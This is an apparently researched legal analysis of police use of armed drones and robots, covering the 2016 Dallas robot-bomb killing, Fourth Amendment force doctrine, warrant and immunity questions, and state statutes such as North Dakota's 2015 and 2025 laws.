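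One of those conditions requires certified personnel to determine that a credible threat exists before they act, which seems to rule out software that detects and jams a drone without a human decision.

The weapons ban in section 363 can still apply when police use a drone to stop a hostile one. A drone that throws a net probably carries no dangerous weapon, but one that fires shotgun shells does, even if officers aim only at other drones, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do to a person. The laws that the Safer Skies Act sets aside do not appear to include section 363, and the interim rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) leaves the FAA's powers unchanged. A department that wanted a shotgun drone would probably need the FAA's authorization and a drone that is on the federal equipment list.

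## Police force by robot under the Fourth Amendment

No federal statute sets out when police may use a robot to hurt or kill a person. The main federal limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Police seize a person when they deliberately stop him by force, including force from a machine. In July 2016, Dallas police deliberately killed someone with a robot, which still appears to be the only time American police have done so.

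### The Dallas killing

On July 7, 2016, people marched through downtown Dallas to protest police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. Shortly before 9 p.m., Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, began shooting at police with a semiautomatic rifle. He killed five officers, injured nine others and wounded two civilians. He killed one of the five by firing from a second-floor window of El Centro College, according to Police1. Officers followed a trail of his blood through the building and cornered him in a hallway.

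Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* describes a SWAT team crowded into a narrow corridor, separated by about 30 feet and some drywall from Johnson, who was firing from behind a corner. Johnson demanded a Black negotiator, and police sent Larry Gordon, who spent about four hours on the standoff, though most reports from that week put the negotiations at about two hours. Police Chief David Brown said Johnson wanted to kill white people, especially white officers. Johnson also claimed to have planted bombs, but police found none downtown.

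Brown decided against using a police sniper because it would have put more officers in danger, the Dallas Observer reported. He told his SWAT commanders to be creative, and they produced a plan in 15 or 20 minutes, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). The team already had explosives, which its breachers use to blast through doors. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) describes one breacher who kept his in a locked crate in his Tahoe.

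Officers attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a bomb-disposal robot the city had bought in 2008 for $151,000. Brown asked how much they were using and told them, "Don't bring the building down." He said that was his only guidance, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. They steered the robot toward Johnson by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him. Two students who had been hiding in the building came out with police on Friday morning.

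In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. According to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, prosecutors said a grand jury had to examine every police shooting, so the referral did not mean that they suspected a crime. A grand jury decides only whether the evidence supports a criminal charge, not whether police violated the Fourth Amendment, and no court appears to have ruled on that question.

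KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that officials had withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. The Columbia Journalism Review found that the city had released none of its own audio or video from that night. The public account of why police acted when they did therefore rests largely on what Brown and his officers have said.

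### How courts judge police force

The Supreme Court set the basic rule on deadly force in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis officer had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence to escape after a burglary. The Court held that police may not kill a suspect just to stop him from escaping. They need good reason to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to officers or others, and they must give a warning where feasible.

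*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the Fourth Amendment test to all force that police use in arrests and stops. Officers had injured a diabetic man who had hurried out of a shop while trying to get sugar. The Court told judges to ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. The main considerations are the seriousness of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. Judges must also allow for how often officers have to make split-second decisions.

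In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a Georgia deputy ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing car, which left the driver paralyzed. The Court upheld the deputy's decision because the driver had endangered pedestrians, other motorists and police. It denied that *Garner* had created a rigid formula for deadly force and said the test is whether the force was reasonable.

*Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case, arose from a traffic stop over unpaid tolls near Houston. When Ashtian Barnes began to drive away, Deputy Roberto Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and shot him dead about two seconds later. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The justices unanimously required courts to consider the whole encounter, because earlier events can make later conduct look more or less threatening. They did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts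 against him.

Looking beyond the moment of the shooting does not necessarily change the result. When *Barnes v. Felix* returned to the Fifth Circuit, Judge Higginbotham (2025) again ruled for Felix, partly because a driver fleeing into rush-hour traffic endangers other people. Three months later, in *Ramirez v. Granado* (2025), the same court reversed a ruling in favor of a Texas officer. 600 Camp's *Clearly Established, Sort Of* (2026) explains that a jury could find that the man the officer killed posed no immediate threat, since he was running away with his back turned.

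### Whether a robot makes deadly force harder to justify

The law professor Elizabeth Joh described the central difficulty soon after the Dallas killing, in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). Courts give latitude to officers in danger, but that latitude is harder to justify when an officer acts through a robot, and software feels no fear. Joh asks whether the law should therefore allow robots to use force in fewer situations.

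Isaacs and colleagues separate rules that limit police from rules that give them extra power. They argue that the limits should usually apply to robots, because an arbitrary search does the same harm whether a person or a robot conducts it. The extra powers, such as patting down a suspect for weapons during a stop, often exist to protect officers, and a robot has little need of that protection. By this reasoning, an officer's latitude to shoot in self-defense should not extend to someone operating a robot from down the street.

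The argument is sound when the officer's own safety is the only reason for force. But *Garner* also lets police use deadly force to protect other people, so a court has to consider everyone the suspect threatens. In Dallas, the robot let its operators kill Johnson from outside his line of fire, but Johnson, who had already killed five officers, was still a danger to other people, including the officers near him in the corridor.

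Courts judge force on the facts police knew at the time, so the two hidden students help the police case only if officers had reason to think people were still inside. A threat to the robot should count for little. Joh reasons that if a robot is merely property, police should not use force to defend it, though she adds that courts might come to treat robots as more than property, much as the law protects animals from cruelty. Even if the robot is only property, a man who fires at it shows that he is armed and willing to shoot, and his bullets may go through a wall into the next apartment.

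Police also have to show that the threat was immediate. In 1992, a deputy marshal died in a gunfight at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. The next day, an FBI sniper wounded Kevin Harris as he ran back toward a cabin. In *Harris v. Roderick* (1997), the Ninth Circuit allowed Harris's lawsuit against the sniper to proceed because the earlier violence did not by itself justify shooting Harris on sight. The sniper was at a distance, as a robot operator would be, so the case is one of the better precedents for someone suing over remote force.

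Johnson was a more immediate threat than Harris because he had fired at officers during the standoff. Brown feared that Johnson "would charge us," according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). *Barnes* requires courts to look at the whole encounter, which also helps the police because it includes the five killings. But the encounter also includes the lull in the shooting and Johnson's wounds, and a lawyer for his family could argue that he was growing weaker. The withheld recordings would be important evidence of how dangerous he was in the last few minutes.

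The most serious question about Dallas is whether police could have waited. They had time to design a weapon, so the reason for deferring to split-second decisions hardly applied, and a court could examine the decision to kill more closely than a patrol officer's shot. Still, courts generally require police to choose a reasonable option, not the least harmful one. In *Scott* the Court rejected the argument that the deputy should have given up the chase, partly because such a rule would have rewarded drivers for fleeing recklessly.

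Police can also argue that waiting is dangerous, because a barricaded man may reload, find a hostage or move to another part of the building, and somebody eventually has to go in. Pulling the SWAT team back would have made the officers safer but would have given Johnson more room to move. Before *Barnes*, courts disagreed about how to treat officers who put themselves in danger. As Higginbotham noted in his opinion, the Tenth Circuit considered whether an officer's reckless or deliberate conduct had contributed to the need for force, while the Fourth Circuit treated such conduct as irrelevant. If a robot could have held the corridor in the officers' place, a court that follows the Tenth Circuit might ask whether their decision to be there recklessly contributed to the need for force.

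Police can usually give a warning more easily through a robot. The operator can speak through a loudspeaker without revealing his position, and a suspect who shoots back hits only the machine. Police could reply that a warning might lead a suspect to kill a hostage or destroy the robot, and *Garner* requires a warning only where feasible. In *Ramirez*, the officer fired six of his shots without warning, and the court treated the lack of warning as evidence for the jury. It is unclear from the public record on Dallas whether Gordon warned Johnson that police would kill him if he did not surrender.

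The Dallas killing was probably constitutional, because Johnson had shown that he would keep killing and officers were within his reach. The result might well be different if police had sealed a wounded man alone in a building and sent in a bomb to avoid a long wait. In that case nobody would be in immediate danger, and a robot would make waiting even easier.

Isaacs and colleagues would not leave the matter to judges. They think there is a strong case against arming police robots. If a legislature allows it anyway, they want stricter rules than those for officers on the scene, including a firm duty to de-escalate and independent public review of every use of force. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved the force. They also suggest that lawmakers consider permitting force by robot only where it replaces lethal force with something less dangerous. Joh wants national rules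 because police departments tend to adopt technology first and regulate it later. Congress cannot simply order local police to adopt a policy, so she proposes attaching conditions to federal money for robots.

### Why an explosive differs from a bullet

The Fourth Amendment has no separate rule for explosives. Under *Scott*, a court would ask whether using a pound of C4 was reasonable in the circumstances, and the answer depends partly on who else the blast could hurt. A sniper can aim at one person and see who is behind him, but a blast travels in every direction, throws debris and can start a fire or weaken a wall. Brown's instruction about the building shows that he recognized the risk, but it was little protection for the two students inside.

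Philadelphia police caused a far worse disaster in 1985, when they dropped explosives from a helicopter onto a house occupied by a group called MOVE to destroy a bunker on the roof. The fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and burned down about sixty homes. In 1996 a federal jury held the city liable and awarded $1.5 million to a survivor and to relatives of two of the dead. The police did not use a robot, but they too improvised with explosives during a long standoff and could not control the result.

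An officer with a gun can stop after one shot, so courts judge shots separately. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that let a jury decide whether a Los Angeles officer's last two shots at a man with a knife were excessive, according to Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* (2026). Police cannot stop an explosion partway through, so all of its force has to be justified when they set it off. The operator of a robot with a rifle could pause between shots, and a court might expect someone who is not under fire to reassess the threat more carefully.

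Courts have applied similar reasoning to flash-bang grenades, which police use to stun people with light and noise. In *Boyd v. Benton County* (2004), officers in Oregon tossed one into an apartment where several people were sleeping, without looking first, and it burned a woman. The Ninth Circuit held that the force was excessive, given the danger to bystanders and the lack of a warning. The same questions would apply to a robot that carries a flash-bang through a door, though its camera would often let the operator look first.

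### Less-lethal force

Police have used robots to apply or support less-lethal force more often than to kill, though such cases are still rare. In September 2016 Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect, a case that Isaacs and colleagues count among the few American examples of robotic force. In 2024 a SWAT robot in Lubbock, Texas, put tear gas into the motel room of a man who had fired at officers, then drove onto him and pinned him once he came out.

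*Graham* governs this kind of force, so a court would weigh how badly the weapon hurts people against how much police needed to use it. In *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), a California officer used a stun gun on an unarmed man standing about 20 feet away after a traffic stop. The man fell on his face and broke several teeth. The Ninth Circuit found the force excessive because the man was not threatening anyone or trying to run. The case suggests that police could not lawfully fire a stun gun from a robot simply because a suspect ignores a command. A remote operator would have even less need for force than the officer in *Bryan*, who was there in person.

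Police have a better argument for using a robot's stun gun when a suspect is armed, because it might replace an officer's pistol. But courts judge force by the need for it, so if nobody was in danger, police cannot defend a shock by saying they would otherwise have used a gun.

Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used stun guns, and argues that anyone who lets robots use stun guns accepts that some uses will be fatal. A death does not by itself make the force unconstitutional, because courts ask what a reasonable officer would have expected. But an operator who can see through the camera that a man is standing on a balcony has reason to expect a fatal fall if the robot stuns him.

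### When software makes the decision

The Dallas robot made no decisions. If a robot used force autonomously, a court would first have to decide whether police had seized the victim. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a seizure requires police to stop a person by means they intentionally apply. If a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passerby to a wall, the Court explained, the police may have been negligent but have not violated the Fourth Amendment.

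A robot that fires because of a malfunction resembles the runaway car. A robot that police send to stop a suspect, and that does stop him, fits *Brower*'s rule that police can seize someone with an instrument they set in motion for that purpose. The law is less clear if the software mistakes a neighbor for the suspect, because police intended to use force, but not on the neighbor. Courts have generally found a seizure when an officer deliberately shoots a person he has mistaken for someone else, and they could extend that reasoning to software.

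Judges would also have to decide whose judgment they were reviewing. In *Automated Policing* (2018), Joh notes that courts defer to police partly because of their experience, and she asks whether a decision by software deserves the same deference. Her *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019) argues that automation would undermine the idea that police have a special skill to which judges should defer. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when an officer merely approves what software recommends. Joh warned in 2016 that requiring a person's approval may achieve little if that person cannot understand how the software reached its conclusion. She favored banning robots that use force on their own until policies address control, security and accountability. Isaacs and colleagues would rule out autonomous lethal weapons for police entirely.

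### Sending a robot into a home

Police ordinarily need a warrant to enter a home, and that rule should apply equally when they send in a robot. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager that reveals details they could otherwise learn only by going in. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it held that the government conducted a search when it attached a tracking device to a car and used it to collect information. A robot that enters a living room with a camera both intrudes physically and reveals what is inside.

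The main exceptions to the warrant requirement are consent and emergencies. Police may enter without a warrant to help an injured person or to prevent imminent violence, so they could send a robot into a house where they hear gunfire. In *Fisher v. City of San Jose* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that police who lawfully surround an armed man in an emergency need not stop to get a warrant as the standoff continues.

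Robots could weaken some claims of emergency. If a robot in the yard can watch the exits, police may have time to ask a judge for a warrant. But a robot can also carry a phone to a barricaded man or find a wounded hostage sooner than officers safely could. A court would have to judge how urgent the need was. Even when a warrant or an emergency justifies entry, it does not automatically justify force inside.

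Police who arrest someone at home may make a quick protective sweep for people who might attack them. Isaacs and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't need this protection and that police should send one through the house only if they have reason to believe that others are present. They want lawmakers to require a warrant for any robot that enters a home without consent. They also doubt that older rulings that allowed police to look into a yard from an aircraft are adequate for drones whose zoom lenses can see through a window.

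### Suing over a robot

A person whom local police injure unconstitutionally can sue under a federal civil rights statute, but qualified immunity often protects the officers. The plaintiff must show that an officer violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time. Courts may skip the first question and dismiss the suit on the second, which leaves the law unsettled. Even a plaintiff who proves a violation may recover nothing. In *Boyd* and *Bryan*, the Ninth Circuit found that police had used excessive force but granted the officers immunity because earlier cases had not clearly established that such force was unconstitutional.

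Courts can require precedents with very similar facts. Isaacs and colleagues cite a case in which a police dog bit a man who was sitting with his hands up. An earlier ruling had found it unlawful to release a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court did not consider that case similar enough. Officers could argue that the use of a robot is a bigger difference than whether a suspect was sitting or lying down. Every new sensor or weapon would give them another way to distinguish an older case.

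That argument should have limits. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Supreme Court said officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in new circumstances. If an officer used a robot to shoot a man who had surrendered, the robot's novelty should not give the officer immunity, since the law against killing people who pose no threat is already clear. Immunity would matter most in close cases, such as when an officer uses a drone to fire a stun gun at an agitated man who has a knife but is not near anyone.

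A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. One decision by an official with final authority over the subject can be enough. A chief who personally approves a robot's use of force might expose the city to liability if state and local law give the chief that authority. A written policy authorizing such force would make the city's role easier to prove.

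Isaacs and colleagues expect some victims to sue manufacturers instead, for designing robots that fail to guard against foreseeable harm. They also propose compensating victims outside the courts, because they expect lawsuits to leave some injuries without a remedy.

### Federal agencies' own rules

Federal officers must also follow their agencies' policies on force, which can be stricter than the Constitution. The Justice Department's 2022 policy allowed force only when no reasonably effective, safe and feasible alternative appeared to exist. It reserved deadly force for imminent danger of death or serious injury to an officer or someone else. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies include ICE and the Border Patrol, adopted similar language in 2023.

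Neither policy appears to have a rule specific to armed drones or robots. Their general terms would still apply, and the requirement to consider alternatives would be demanding for an operator who is out of danger and can wait. But an agency can rewrite its policy without Congress, and a violation of the policy does not in itself entitle an injured person to damages. In 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted Homeland Security's revision.

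The lack of a specific rule matters most at Homeland Security, because ICE has already bought a robot that sets off smoke bombs. Someone injured by a federal officer's robot would have a harder time suing than someone injured by local police. The civil rights statute covers people acting under state law, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court made it extremely difficult to sue federal officers for damages directly under the Constitution. The injured person would usually have to sue the United States under a separate statute, without a jury.

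## State limits on armed police drones and robots

States may hold their own police to stricter rules than the Fourth Amendment requires, and several have done so for armed drones. Only North Dakota appears to have a statute on when police may use force with a ground robot. North Dakota's rules took ten years to reach their present form. Most of the argument was about pepper spray, tear gas and stun guns, because hardly anyone in the legislature wanted police to put guns on drones.

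### North Dakota's 2015 drone law

In 2011 North Dakota police arrested Rodney Brossart, who had refused to return a neighbor's stray cows, after a 16-hour standoff at his ranch. They found him with the help of a Predator drone that the Department of Homeland Security used to patrol the Canadian border. Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, later introduced a bill to make police get a warrant before watching people by drone. He told senators that the Brossart case had not inspired the bill, although many people assumed it had. His first attempt, in 2013, passed the House but failed in the Senate.

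Becker's second attempt, House Bill 1328 of 2015, also dealt with weapons. Its original wording, struck through in a marked-up copy of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328*, would have barred agencies from authorizing a drone armed with "any lethal or nonlethal weapons." It listed firearms, pepper spray, beanbag guns, mace and sound-based weapons as examples.

Police groups, the state commerce department and promoters of the drone industry around Grand Forks opposed the bill. According to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2015 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2015), committee chair Kim Koppelman invited police representatives to propose amendments and reported that they would then be neutral. Bruce Burkett, a lobbyist for the North Dakota Peace Officers Association, testified two years later that police had spent two weeks on their draft and that it became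 most of the law. The draft deleted the words "or nonlethal", the list of examples, and a section that would have let people sue over violations.

The committee took up the amendment on February 18, 2015, when the House majority leader wanted every remaining bill out of committee by the end of the day. One member, Kris Wallman, complained of seeing the amendment for the first time. The minutes record discussion of warrants and university research but not of weapons. The committee approved the amended bill 9 to 4.

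Becker disliked the change but did not fight it, because he wanted the warrant requirement to pass. At a Senate hearing in March, he said there should be "a nice red line" against weapons on drones because officers make decisions differently when they are far from the action. The senators left the weapons clause as it was. According to LegiScan's *ND HB1328* (2015), the final votes were 29 to 17 in the Senate and 78 to 14 in the House, and the governor signed the bill on April 15.

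### Whether North Dakota "legalized" armed drones

In August 2015, The Daily Beast's *First State Legalizes Taser Drones for Cops, Thanks to a Lobbyist* (2015) reported that North Dakota had become the first state to let police put less-lethal weapons on drones. NPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) repeated the claim, and it spread worldwide.

The final text of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328* (2015) forbids agencies to authorize a drone "armed with any lethal weapons" and does not mention other weapons. No North Dakota statute had restricted weapons on police drones before, so police lost the power to put lethal weapons on drones and gained no new power to arm them. Police Magazine's *North Dakota OKs Less-Lethal Drones* (2015) misdescribed the bill as explicitly allowing less-lethal force, although it correctly noted that the state had previously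 had no rule on force by drone.

The Grand Forks Herald reviewed state laws passed from 2013 to 2015 and found that police in 43 states, as well as North Dakota, could put a less-lethal weapon on a drone. Becker gave the Herald's article to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee, which reprinted it in its *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017).

The headlines had some basis. Legislators considered a complete ban and removed half of it at the request of the police. That history would have defeated any later argument in court that the law implicitly barred pepper spray on drones.

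### Two failed attempts to widen the ban

In 2017 Becker introduced House Bill 1167, which would have barred less-lethal weapons too and let people sue. Michael Reitan, the West Fargo police chief and president of the peace officers' association, had already told NPR that SWAT teams wanted the option of using a drone to pepper-spray a barricaded suspect. The sheriff of Grand Forks County, whose department was the only one in the state with clearance to fly drones in 2015, had said it had no intention of arming them. Becker had replied that department policies change and that people should not have to depend on the policies of each city and county.

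Burkett told the committee that the police association would accept the wider weapons ban "no problem" but objected to the section on lawsuits, which he thought singled out police who had done nothing wrong. Instead of deleting that section, the committee voted 9 to 4 against the bill. DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, reported that the full House rejected it.

In 2019 Becker tried again to ban all weapons on police drones. This time a sheriffs' association opposed the ban directly, arguing that less-lethal weapons on drones could keep both residents and officers safe. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) also record a long debate over what counts as a weapon. Becker offered to simplify his bill by striking the word "lethal" from the existing law, so that police could not arm a drone with any weapon. Representative Bernie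 Satrom then pointed out that the state's definition of a dangerous weapon excludes aerosols containing CS gas, the usual form of tear gas. A ban on all "weapons" might therefore not have covered tear gas, the less-lethal weapon that legislators discussed most.

Members also disagreed about using armed drones at protests like those against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, where police and demonstrators clashed for months south of Bismarck in 2016 and 2017. One member thought that dropping tear gas or smoke from a drone could be a good way to deter a crowd. Another thought that armed drones over the pipeline protesters would have made things worse. Koppelman, still the chairman, said he had heard the claim that North Dakota was the first state to weaponize drones, but "we did just the opposite." The committee rejected the bill 8 to 6, and the 2015 wording stayed in force.

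### Other states' bans

Maine, Virginia and Illinois have statutes specific to government drones that prohibit weapons of every kind. Minnesota also forbids its police to arm drones, though newspaper lists of states with these bans usually omit it.

| State | Machines covered | Weapons covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Police drones that can record or watch | "Weaponized," undefined | None |
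| Virginia | Drones of any state or local agency | "Weaponized," undefined | Wallops Island; drones that disable other drones; military and National Guard training |
| Illinois | Police drones | Any "lethal or non-lethal weapon," with a list | None |
| North Dakota | Police drones, and ground robots with some autonomy | Lethal weapons barred on drones and restricted on robots; less-lethal weapons restricted on both | Set out below |
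| New York (S3049, a bill) | Police robots, apparently including drones | Any device designed to injure | None |

Illinois has the clearest wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Use of weapons* (2023) forbids police to put any weapon on a drone or use one from it. The ban includes guns, laser weapons, irritants and kinetic impact projectiles. A department breaks this rule by attaching a beanbag launcher to its drone, even if the drone never takes off. The Illinois Attorney General interprets the law the same way in written guidance to police.

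The Maine Legislature's *Regulation of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2015) provides that a police agency may "in no case" use a weaponized drone. A police chief or the governor may approve emergency flights before a department has adopted the required written standards, but the weapons ban still applies. A town council or similar body must also approve any purchase of a police drone. The statute's definition of a drone covers only aircraft that can carry out audio or visual surveillance. This leaves a small gap, though police could hardly aim a weapon from a drone with no camera.

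Neither Maine nor Virginia defines "weaponized." The Herald took the word to include less-lethal weapons, which is the natural reading, since a stun gun is plainly a weapon. A department could still argue that pepper spray or a blinding light doesn't count. Illinois settled the question by naming irritants.

Maine and Virginia also forbid police to "facilitate" the use of an armed drone. This seems to prevent a local department from getting around the ban by asking another agency to fly one for it. North Dakota police borrowed the unarmed Predator in a similar way in 2011. Illinois law has no ban on facilitating, although a department that directed another agency's armed drone would arguably be "using" the weapon itself.

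The Code of Virginia's *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by public bodies; search warrant required*, last amended in 2026, has the most exceptions. It allows armed drones in operations at the spaceport and naval facilities on Wallops Island. It also exempts any drone "designed and used for the purpose of disabling another unmanned aircraft system." State law would therefore let a Virginia police department fly a drone that throws nets at other drones, and perhaps one that shoots at them, though the federal weapons ban would still apply to a gun. Police could not use the same drone against a person, because the exception depends on the drone's use as well as its design.

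The other states usually listed are Florida, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin. Their bans are the criminal laws that also cover private owners, and they use general terms such as "persons" or "whoever". Lists of states probably disagree because some count only statutes on police drones, which leaves these laws out.

It is not certain that state laws against armed drones bind police. Courts sometimes presume that general words in a statute do not cover the government, and Nevada's general definition of a "person" excludes government agencies. An individual officer is still a person and could in theory face charges. Wisconsin exempts members of the armed forces and National Guard on official duty, which suggests that legislators thought official users needed an exemption, but it does not exempt police. North Carolina's exception for federally authorized drones would let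 a police department arm a drone with the FAA's permission. Oregon's rule against using projectile-firing drones for crowd management makes little sense unless the law covers police. Enforcing any of these laws against an officer would require a local prosecutor willing to bring charges.

For now, these laws overlap with the federal ban on flying armed drones, and the FAA appears never to have exempted a police department. The state laws will matter more if the FAA grants the police union's request for a trial of less-lethal drones. Police in North Dakota could take part, but those in Illinois, Maine, Minnesota and Virginia could not unless their legislatures changed the law.

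None of these bans covers a ground robot. Illinois, for example, bars police departments from putting pepper spray on a drone but not on a four-legged robot, and no Illinois statute on armed machines limits how officers use that robot.

### New York's proposed police ban

New York's *Senate Bill S3049* would bar police agencies from authorizing the use, attempted use or threatened use of a robot armed with any weapon, including one meant to cause only "nonlethal injury." Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar introduced the bill in January 2025. It is separate from S3133, the state's proposed general ban. Its definition of a robot covers any system that senses, processes and acts, whether a computer or a distant person operates it. That seems to include drones as well as hand-steered ground robots.

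The bill would bar police from using any robot, armed or not, "in any manner that can potentially cause injury." This would cover flying an unarmed drone into a person's face, which most of the proposed general bans do not cover. It would also cover much ordinary police work, because a 75-pound robot can fall down stairs onto someone. The bill has no exception for bomb disposal. A disrupter is probably not a weapon under the bill, since its purpose is to take bombs apart, but firing one near people can hurt them.

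Another clause forbids using robots for surveillance, which the bill defines as "any observation or monitoring of civilians." That would end most police drone flights in the state, including flights sent to emergencies ahead of officers. It would also make it hard to send any robot with a camera into a building with people inside.

Legislators introduced earlier versions of S3049 in the sessions that began in 2021 and 2023. The current bill appears never to have left the Senate Codes Committee, and it expires when the session closes at the end of 2026. The surveillance clause would probably reduce its support among legislators who would accept a ban on weapons alone.

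### How House Bill 1613 came about

North Dakota took up the subject again in 2025 and passed a bill very different from the one Representative Jared Hendrix introduced. The first draft of House Bill 1613 did not mention weapons. It would have barred officers from using a drone or robot to serve an arrest warrant, take someone into custody, negotiate with a hostage-taker or direct traffic. Officers would also have needed a warrant to use one to gather evidence or watch public events.

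In testimony to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee, police from Bismarck, Mandan, Grand Forks and Stutsman County opposed this draft, as did the state's associations of police chiefs and peace officers. Sergeant Dustin Miller, who ran Bismarck's drone team, said that getting a warrant often takes two to three hours, too long when officers need to check a house for a gunman. Casey Yunck, a Stutsman County sergeant, thought the ban on making arrests by drone addressed something no police pilot would attempt, flying a drone right up to a person. Yunck added that a department can replace a robot that a suspect smashes but not a dead officer.

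Hendrix responded in early February with a draft that did address force. It would have let police use deadly force by drone or robot only if the force was immediately necessary to prevent death or serious injury, no reasonable alternative existed, and a supervisor had approved it where time allowed. The department would have had to report each case to the attorney general within 24 hours. Officers who broke the rules would have been liable for damages, and the state police licensing board could have revoked the licenses of those who used unjustified deadly force.

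The committee set this draft aside and instead chose to extend the existing drone law to robots, which meant that neither drones nor robots could carry a lethal weapon. The House passed that version 91 to 0 on February 12, according to Plural.

The Senate committee then heard police and the technology industry object to the definition of a robot and to the effect on bomb squads' disrupters. On April 9, Senator Jose Castaneda offered an amendment that narrowed the definition and added rules on force. The new rules allowed police to kill people with robots under certain conditions, though none of the police who submitted written testimony had asked for that permission. The minutes do not show who wanted that clause.

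The Senate passed the amended bill 46 to 0, and the House accepted it 91 to 0 on April 21. In February, the House had voted 91 to 0 to keep lethal weapons off every police robot, but the amended bill allowed them on some. Members may have thought the amendment was a technical correction, or the agreement of the police may have been enough for them.

### What the 2025 law allows

The rules that the North Dakota Legislative Assembly finally enacted depend on the kind of weapon and the kind of machine.

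Lethal weapons remain illegal on police drones, without exception. A drone that flies itself may also count as a robot under the statute, but the drone ban would still apply because the more lenient robot rule doesn't lift it.

A police robot may use a lethal weapon only if an officer controls the weapon remotely, the weapon "cannot be activated autonomously," and the purpose is to neutralize a dangerous object or protect someone's life.

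The clause on objects covers any inanimate object that might explode or that immediately threatens the public or someone's property. Bomb squads can therefore keep using disrupters. Police could apparently also have a robot shoot out the tires of an empty truck rolling toward a building.

The clause on people requires "an imminent and substantial risk of serious bodily injury or death" to an officer or someone else, in a situation where an officer could legally use lethal force. The better reading is that the risk must be to an actual person. On that reading, the operator could not use lethal force against a man who fires at a robot in an empty house with nobody else within range, even though an officer in the robot's place might have been entitled to shoot him. A department might argue that the reference to what an officer could do lets the operator imagine an officer standing where the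 robot stands. That reference again raises the question of whether a remote operator gets the latitude that courts give to officers in danger.

The clause is also somewhat stricter than *Tennessee v. Garner*, because police may use a robot to kill a fleeing suspect only if the danger is imminent.

The final law dropped the requirement in Hendrix's draft that no reasonable alternative exist. A department with a self-driving robot could therefore do what Dallas police did, as long as the gunman was still an imminent danger, even if officers could have waited him out.

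For less-lethal weapons on drones or robots, the law sets the same two conditions about control but none about purpose. Under this statute alone, an officer may use a drone to pepper-spray a person who merely refuses to leave a park, although the Fourth Amendment and federal aviation law may prevent it. The 2025 law comes closer than the 2015 law to what the 2015 headlines described, because it mentions less-lethal weapons on drones and sets out how police may use them.

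Before authorizing force by drones or robots, a department must adopt a policy on such force that identifies who may authorize it. The law does not specify what else the policy must contain, how senior the authorizing officer must be, or whether the public or an elected body has a role, so a one-page policy that lets every shift supervisor authorize force would comply.

A department that deploys a robot with a lethal weapon must also document how it met the legal conditions, even if the robot never fires. This requirement does not cover less-lethal weapons. The public can request the records under the state's open-records law, but no state official receives a report automatically, though the attorney general would have under Hendrix's draft.

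The law sets no penalty for breaking these rules and gives injured people no new right to sue. It regulates what an agency may "authorize," so an officer who fires a robot's weapon without permission might not put the agency in breach. An injured person could still sue under ordinary law and cite the violation as evidence of carelessness. The violation would help less in a federal civil rights case, because breaking a state law does not in itself violate the Fourth Amendment.

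### Software that picks the target

North Dakota's conditions on control in effect allow a weapon to fire only when a person decides that it should. Many people who would ban autonomous weapons but accept remotely operated ones want a rule of this kind. How much the rule accomplishes depends on what counts as a decision.

Suppose police send a robot with a rifle into a warehouse where a gunman is hiding among workers. The robot navigates on its own, and its software identifies a figure as armed, draws a red box around him on the operator's screen and keeps the rifle pointed at his chest. The operator then presses a button to fire.

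The weapon did not activate itself, so the department has met that condition. Whether it met the other is debatable, because the statute defines "remotely" as "directly controlled by human action and decisions." The department would say that pressing the button was both an action and a decision. A lawyer for the dead man could answer that aiming is part of controlling a rifle, and that software aimed this one. The lawyer could add that the software also made the important decision, which was whom in the warehouse to shoot.

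A court would probably accept software that steadies a weapon on a target the operator has chosen, because the operator is still in control in any ordinary sense. A shot is much harder to defend if the operator could not see a gun and relied on the software's red box. The statute does not clearly distinguish these cases. A drafter could distinguish them by requiring the operator to identify both the target and the threat from what the operator can see or hear.

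Better software would not remove the difficulty and might make it worse, because an operator who has seen the red box be right 99 times in a row has little reason to doubt it the next time. Joh's warning about people approving decisions made by software they do not understand applies to North Dakota's rule as written.

Advance approval is an easier case. If an officer orders the robot to shoot anyone who comes through a certain door in the next five minutes, the officer has made a decision of sorts, but the weapon fires when the software detects a person, much as a spring gun fires when someone trips it. The weapon is activating itself, which the statute forbids.

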